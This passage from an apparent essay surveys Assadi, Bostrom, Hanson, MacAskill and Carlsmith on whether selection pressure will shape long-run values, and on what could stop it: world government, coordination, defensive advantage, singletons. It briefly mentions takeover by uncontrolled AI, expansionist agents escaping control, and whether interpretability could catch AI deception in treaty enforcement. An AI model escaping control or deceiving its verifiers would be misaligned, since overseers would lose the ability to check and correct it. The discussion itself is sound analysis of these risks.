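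All of this evidence covers very short periods. In the market with fines, each run had about 19 replacements among 20 agents, less than one complete turnover. The change was so large because selection was extremely harsh. An agent that answered 37% of questions correctly lost an average of 215 units a round from a starting balance of 1,000 and went bankrupt in about five rounds. If 1% of a population held a value with a 1% advantage, only about 1.1% would hold it after ten generations. No experiment with a dozen agents could detect that change.

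The underlying models also stayed the same throughout each experiment, so selection could change an agent's instructions or strategy but not what the model had learned in training. Over longer periods, developers replace the models, and the values of the new ones depend on choices that were not part of these experiments.

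## What would stop selection from deciding

Developers choose the values of each new AI model, but they choose under pressure from other developers. Selection will keep shaping the results unless something relieves that pressure. Assadi names three conditions that could relieve it: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders.

### A world government

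A world government would have a monopoly on legitimate force wherever people or their successors live, so it could ban practices that give their users an advantage but lead to outcomes nobody wants. If uploads won contracts by giving up all leisure, for example, a ban would have to be global to work, because a national ban would send the contracts abroad.

Assadi sees some support for this possibility in a long trend towards larger units of organisation. Single cells came before animals and animal colonies, and small bands of foragers came before cities and empires. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that did would also have to last. If the Earth stays habitable for another 500 million years, a government that broke up after a million would have ruled for 0.2% of that time.

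Countries might hand over power voluntarily. Hanson has suggested that national elites are merging into a global elite that could gradually become a kind of government, and very different countries already regulate human cloning in similar ways. But international bodies cannot use force against states that defy them. CWPS (2025), which supports a federal world government, concedes that more than a century of organised campaigning has not brought one closer, and that international organisations have weakened in recent decades.

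Bostrom warns against judging the long run by current politics. Assadi gives the example of someone in the year 600 who wondered whether one state would ever control the Middle East and North Africa. That person would probably have considered the Persian and Byzantine empires but not Islam, which did not yet exist.

The other route is conquest by a country that grows much faster than the rest. The Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to 95%. That is somewhat generous, since a country that started at 15% and outgrew the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain would reach about 76%. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill expects AI to accelerate growth so sharply that even a small lead could become decisive, though several countries might accelerate together.

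Wealth alone might not determine how much influence a country has. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more influence than that suggests. The first country that could reliably block nuclear missiles might be able to conquer the world without being much richer than its rivals.

### Agreements among many powers

Competitors can also restrain themselves without a common ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places and moved along by one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the best spots. They enforced the rules themselves. Assadi also cites the international agreement to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

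These cases show that such coordination is possible. But a treaty against building certain kinds of minds would be much harder to check than fishing rules, because fishers can easily see who is in the wrong place.

Even rational powers can fail to agree, for two reasons that Assadi takes from the political scientist James Fearon. Each may know things about its own strength that the others don't, and revealing them may weaken it. For example, a country may be unable to prove that its nuclear forces would survive a surprise attack without helping an enemy destroy them. Powers may also be unable to guarantee that they will keep an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so it takes 60% of the disputed land without a fight. The extra land makes it stronger, and nothing stops it from demanding more.

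Technology might help with both problems. Countries could leave large deposits with a third party and lose the money if they cheated. They could also build machines together to enforce a treaty, but each would have to trust that the others had not sabotaged the design. A 2015 programming contest showed how hard it is to be sure of this. Contestants had to write software for an imaginary inspection of nuclear warheads that would secretly help one side cheat but look harmless to expert reviewers. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could claim to have dismantled weapons that it still had.

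MacAskill is more hopeful in the Forethought essay. He argues that if people learn to read the inner workings of AI systems, two countries could check that all their military and police systems would obey a treaty, and the treaty could then last indefinitely. In reply to similar hopes, Assadi says that advanced AI systems may understand their own workings no better than people understand their brains. It is too early to be confident that technology will favour honesty over deception.

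Greater wealth might also make agreement easier, because people who already have plenty gain less from taking more. But this depends on how human desires work now. An agent with expansion-only values never has enough, so if selection made such agents common, wealth would no longer make peace more attractive.

### Defences strong enough to ignore rivals

If attackers could not take a community's resources, it could live as it liked and let its rivals do the same. Groups whose values slow their growth might compete hard until they were safe from attack and only then act on those values. Assadi notes that in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so completely that none can reach another. But people would have to care enough about the distant future to give up consumption until they were safe.

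Defensive advantages have been temporary in the past, as castles and trenches protected their owners only until somebody invented a way past them. MacAskill argues in the Forethought essay that the advantage could become permanent if defenders still had it once nothing important was left to invent. Conquest would then stop changing who holds power. If star systems were easy to defend, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. Those owners would be whoever arrived first if settlers could claim what they found, or whoever was richest if governments auctioned the systems.

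A lasting defensive advantage would therefore preserve whatever distribution of power existed when it began. It would protect humane values only if the people who held them still had some power at that point.

It would also protect a community's resources but not its share of the total, so the community could still lose out in Bostrom's second sense. If the community owned 10% of all settled resources and stopped growing, it would own only 1% once its rivals had expanded the total tenfold. Its share would stop falling once there were no new resources left to claim.

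### A lower bound on the probability

Assadi combines the three conditions in one formula:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

The paper gives no estimates, so the following figures are invented. If the three probabilities are 50%, 60% and 50%, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least 15%, assuming that neither extinction nor a takeover by uncontrolled AI comes first. If there is a 20% chance that one of them does, the minimum falls to 12%.

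The formula assumes that an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are absent, which is open to doubt. Competition might have no consistent effect on values if agents with different values could compete equally well, or it might lead to an outcome people would have chosen anyway. If only half of the worlds with none of the three conditions ended in an evolutionary future, they would contribute 0.075 instead of 0.15. On the other hand, a world government could collapse or choose not to interfere, so the formula gives a minimum, not an estimate.

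The conditions also affect one another. If no world government forms because defences are too strong for anyone to conquer the world, the third condition becomes more likely. If none forms because states cannot trust one another, the second becomes less likely.

Assadi concludes that dismissing an evolutionary future requires being very confident that at least one of three conditions will hold. Three more modest beliefs could add up to that confidence. If someone gave each condition an 80% chance of holding, even if the earlier ones had failed, the lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future would be only 0.8%. But 80% is hard to justify for any of the three.

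### How a singleton could change what is fit

Bostrom argues that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run. Laws and customs already help determine which ways of life spread, so a society could deliberately arrange them to favour the agents it values. He rejects the complaint that this would mean helping the unfit, because a society's rules partly define who is fit.

Suppose half of a federation's wealth belongs to uploads that keep whole, conscious minds, and their wealth grows by 3% a year. The other half belongs to uploads that rent out or replace most of their minds, and it grows by 5%. If the government taxes the second group 1% of its wealth each year and gives the money to the first, both groups grow by 4% and neither displaces the other. A ban on outsourcing would also protect whole minds, but everyone's wealth would then grow by only 3%. This is why Bostrom prefers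 taxes and subsidies for most purposes.

Now suppose the federation has an equally rich neighbour where everyone outsources and wealth grows by 5% a year. After a century the neighbour is 2.6 times as rich as the federation, and after 500 years about 120 times as rich. Selection now acts on states rather than individuals. A government that foresaw this might drop the tax long before it fell behind. A singleton has no such neighbour, so it could keep the tax indefinitely.

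Bostrom also explains why individuals could not solve the problem by spending their own money on the lives they value. More productive rivals might rob them or persuade governments to change the law. Their heirs might want something else. If a million people hoped that conscious, playful minds would still exist in the distant future, each could reason that their own contribution would make no difference, and nobody would contribute.

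A singleton could be a dictatorship, but it could also be a democratic world government, a stable alliance or a widely shared moral code with some means of enforcement. Assadi's second condition would therefore count as a singleton in Bostrom's sense if the coordination were complete and permanent, so the two disagree less than their different terms make it seem. The main difference is that Assadi thinks strong defences could also be enough.

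Bostrom's singleton could leave most of life alone and intervene only when something threatened its basic laws. It could let unconscious machines do useful work while limiting what they owned. If it settled space, it could build a desire to obey those laws into every settler, as long as settlers reliably passed that desire on.

But a government that could stop every challenger could also suppress its critics. Bostrom acknowledges that an oppressive regime might become global and permanent. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, thinks a worldwide totalitarian state could be unusually stable because nobody would see a better society elsewhere and the state could stagnate without falling behind rivals.

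MacAskill's Forethought essay describes the same stability in a country that dominates all others. It would face no foreign rivals, and advanced AI could help its leaders foresee disasters and avoid mistakes. MacAskill also expects that people who seize that much power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic. Bostrom's peaceful examples show that a singleton need not be a tyranny, but they don't explain how to prevent tyranny.

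### Competition and decay inside a singleton

Ending competition between states would not end it between companies, religions, ministries or copies of programs. For example, a ministry that flattered the leaders might grow at the expense of one that told them the truth, and flattery would spread through the government. Bostrom replies that a singleton would have to regulate its internal competitors too, with taxes and perhaps bans on the most dangerous kinds of agent. Carlsmith wonders whether this would mean shutting down selection at every level, and whether anyone could do that.

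Stopping selection from deciding which values last may not require ending all competition. Restaurants, for example, could compete for diners without threatening a constitution. But officials would have to recognise harmful competition before it changed the government, and they would be subject to selection themselves because they would be competing for promotion.

Hanson raises a different objection in *Will World Government Rot?* (2021), which is that a world government might decay like a firm, with nothing to replace it. Large software systems become harder to change as programmers add features, until somebody replaces them. Legal systems grow more tangled, older firms grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall. But industries with many firms and whole ecosystems keep improving, partly because new members replace old ones. He leaves the question open and asks whether a simple government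 made of fairly independent parts would last longer.

Some of these examples are less worrying than others. Software decays partly because hardware and customers' needs keep changing, which would happen less in a technologically mature world. Reform can also help, as when the emperor Justinian simplified Roman law. One reader suggests that a world government should limit itself to handling planet-wide threats and protecting basic rights, so that its parts could fail and recover separately. That would keep some benefits of competition but also let selection continue among the parts.

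Decay might not bring a world government down quickly either, because it would have no competitor to lose to, as a badly run firm does. If it did eventually collapse, decentralised competition would resume, and the government would only have postponed its result.

The same disagreement appears in the debate about a "long reflection". Some philosophers propose that once humanity is safe from extinction, it should spend centuries or longer working out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps such as settling space. Hanson (2021) argues against this in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. He says that within a few decades, many small choices add up to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse, and that preventing all of them would take a far more intrusive government than preventing nuclear war would. He adds that people would get used to a static world, and that a small group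 could prolong the pause forever if ending it required a strong consensus.

A commenter on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* replies that the pause need only forbid changes that nobody could reverse even in principle. Another answers that perhaps nothing short of extinction is irreversible if people are willing to pay enough. Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, adds that restricting material progress might make people less rational and less capable of moral progress, which would defeat the pause's purpose.

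Hanson later worried about a world government that worked well. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he considers "futarchy", a system in which voters or leaders choose goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. Futarchy might make a world government competent enough to last. If that government's goal were to preserve itself and keep its residents happy, it could block all rivals while the population slowly shrank towards extinction.

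### Civilisations that never held back

Even a successful singleton might eventually meet aliens who had never restrained competition among themselves. Assadi notes that the problem returns whenever civilisations from different planets meet, but leaves it aside. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson expects humanity's descendants to face expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, which would prevent any ruler of Earth's civilisation from fixing its values forever. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill estimates a roughly 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if life on Earth died out or never produced another intelligent species.

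Carlsmith concedes that a restrained civilisation would lose to fully developed power-seekers, or waste resources in an arms race with them. But he thinks the most natural explanation for why we see no aliens is that life is extremely rare, and he would not be surprised if no aliens were within reach. He distrusts the more elaborate reasoning behind predictions like Hanson's, though he admits he could be wrong.

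Even if aliens exist, the objection is weaker than it looks, because a civilisation can limit competition among its own members while still expanding and arming itself quickly. It would be at a serious disadvantage only if the most competitive strategy destroyed what the civilisation was trying to protect, or if its own rules made it stagnate. The choice to limit competition would matter a great deal even if aliens overturned it after a billion years, since that is about 100,000 times as long as people have farmed.

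### Too much control or too little

Carlsmith finds the possible limits on competition frightening. Governments might have to ban creating agents that value only expansion, or restrict space settlement, reproduction, technology and weapons. He compares this to Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. People who favour more control tend to imagine their preferred version, but they might get a totalitarian or incompetent one. The result could also resemble a guild or monopoly that keeps out newcomers and stops learning.

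He still thinks the best futures would require much restraint on competition, at least for agents that value only expansion. Treaties would not restrain such agents, and a fully competitive world might be very bad. People may also need similar controls for other reasons, such as stopping anyone from creating sadistic minds or using a technology that could destroy everything.

How much control it would take to stop selection from deciding depends on how many kinds of values would have to be restrained. If values that aim only at expansion were the only serious threat, a government could ban them and let all others compete. But if selection pushed agents towards those values gradually, it would be hard to say where the ban should begin.

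Hanson reaches the opposite judgement in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. MacAskill suggested international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market. He accepted that this would lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. Hanson thinks the power needed to enforce such rules is more dangerous. Competition may make values converge in the long run, but he expects them to converge much faster under a central authority or a global mob. He suspects that many people favour regulation because they are sure they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose.

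The review also argues that immortality does not make values stable, since cities and firms can last indefinitely and still change their goals. This is in some tension with Hanson's warning, because a world government's values might change too. But the government could suppress alternatives for centuries even as its aims changed, and no outside competitor would correct it.

Carlsmith and Hanson disagree partly about whether it would be easier to undo too much competition or too much world government. People could restrict competition later unless expansionist agents had already escaped or taken over, and they could dissolve a world government unless its rulers had made that impossible. Since either mistake could become permanent, the narrowest effective limits on competition seem best, preferably enforced by several powers. Assadi also suggests that coordination among many powers may be more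 promising than a world government. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, proposes a world of many sovereign cultures instead of a single ideal society, but someone would still have to stop one culture from conquering the others.

### If competition never ends

Even if nothing restrains competition, early choices can matter, because selection may not lead to the same values from every starting point. Several outcomes can be stable, as with norms that punishment keeps in place, and early events can then determine which one a population reaches.

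Suppose agents meet at random and follow one of two codes of conduct. Two agents who share the first code gain 3 each, two who share the second gain 2 each, and a mismatched pair gains nothing. The first code spreads only if more than 40% of agents already follow it. If 35% do, selection removes it, even though everyone would be better off if all followed it. A campaign that raised its share from 35% to 45% early on could have a permanent effect without stopping competition.

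Biology offers some evidence that early features can survive fierce competition, since animals still carry features they inherited from ancestors hundreds of millions of years ago. MacAskill suggests in the Forethought essay that the founders of the United States may have had a similarly lasting influence. The liberal values in their constitution have lasted for more than two centuries, and could last far longer if the country led the development of AI and built its later institutions around them.

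Such influence is useful only if people can also predict whether its effects will be good. A choice could change the next million years in ways nobody today could foresee. Assadi adds that anyone who thinks competition usually overrides leaders' decisions should also doubt that leaders can simply decide to stop it.

Some who expect competition to continue therefore recommend trying to create successors whose flourishing would be good in itself, rather than building machines to preserve a fixed list of goals. Parents do something similar when they pass on values without controlling their grandchildren's lives. But a value that put its holders at a disadvantage in all of the stable outcomes would still disappear, however early people chose it.
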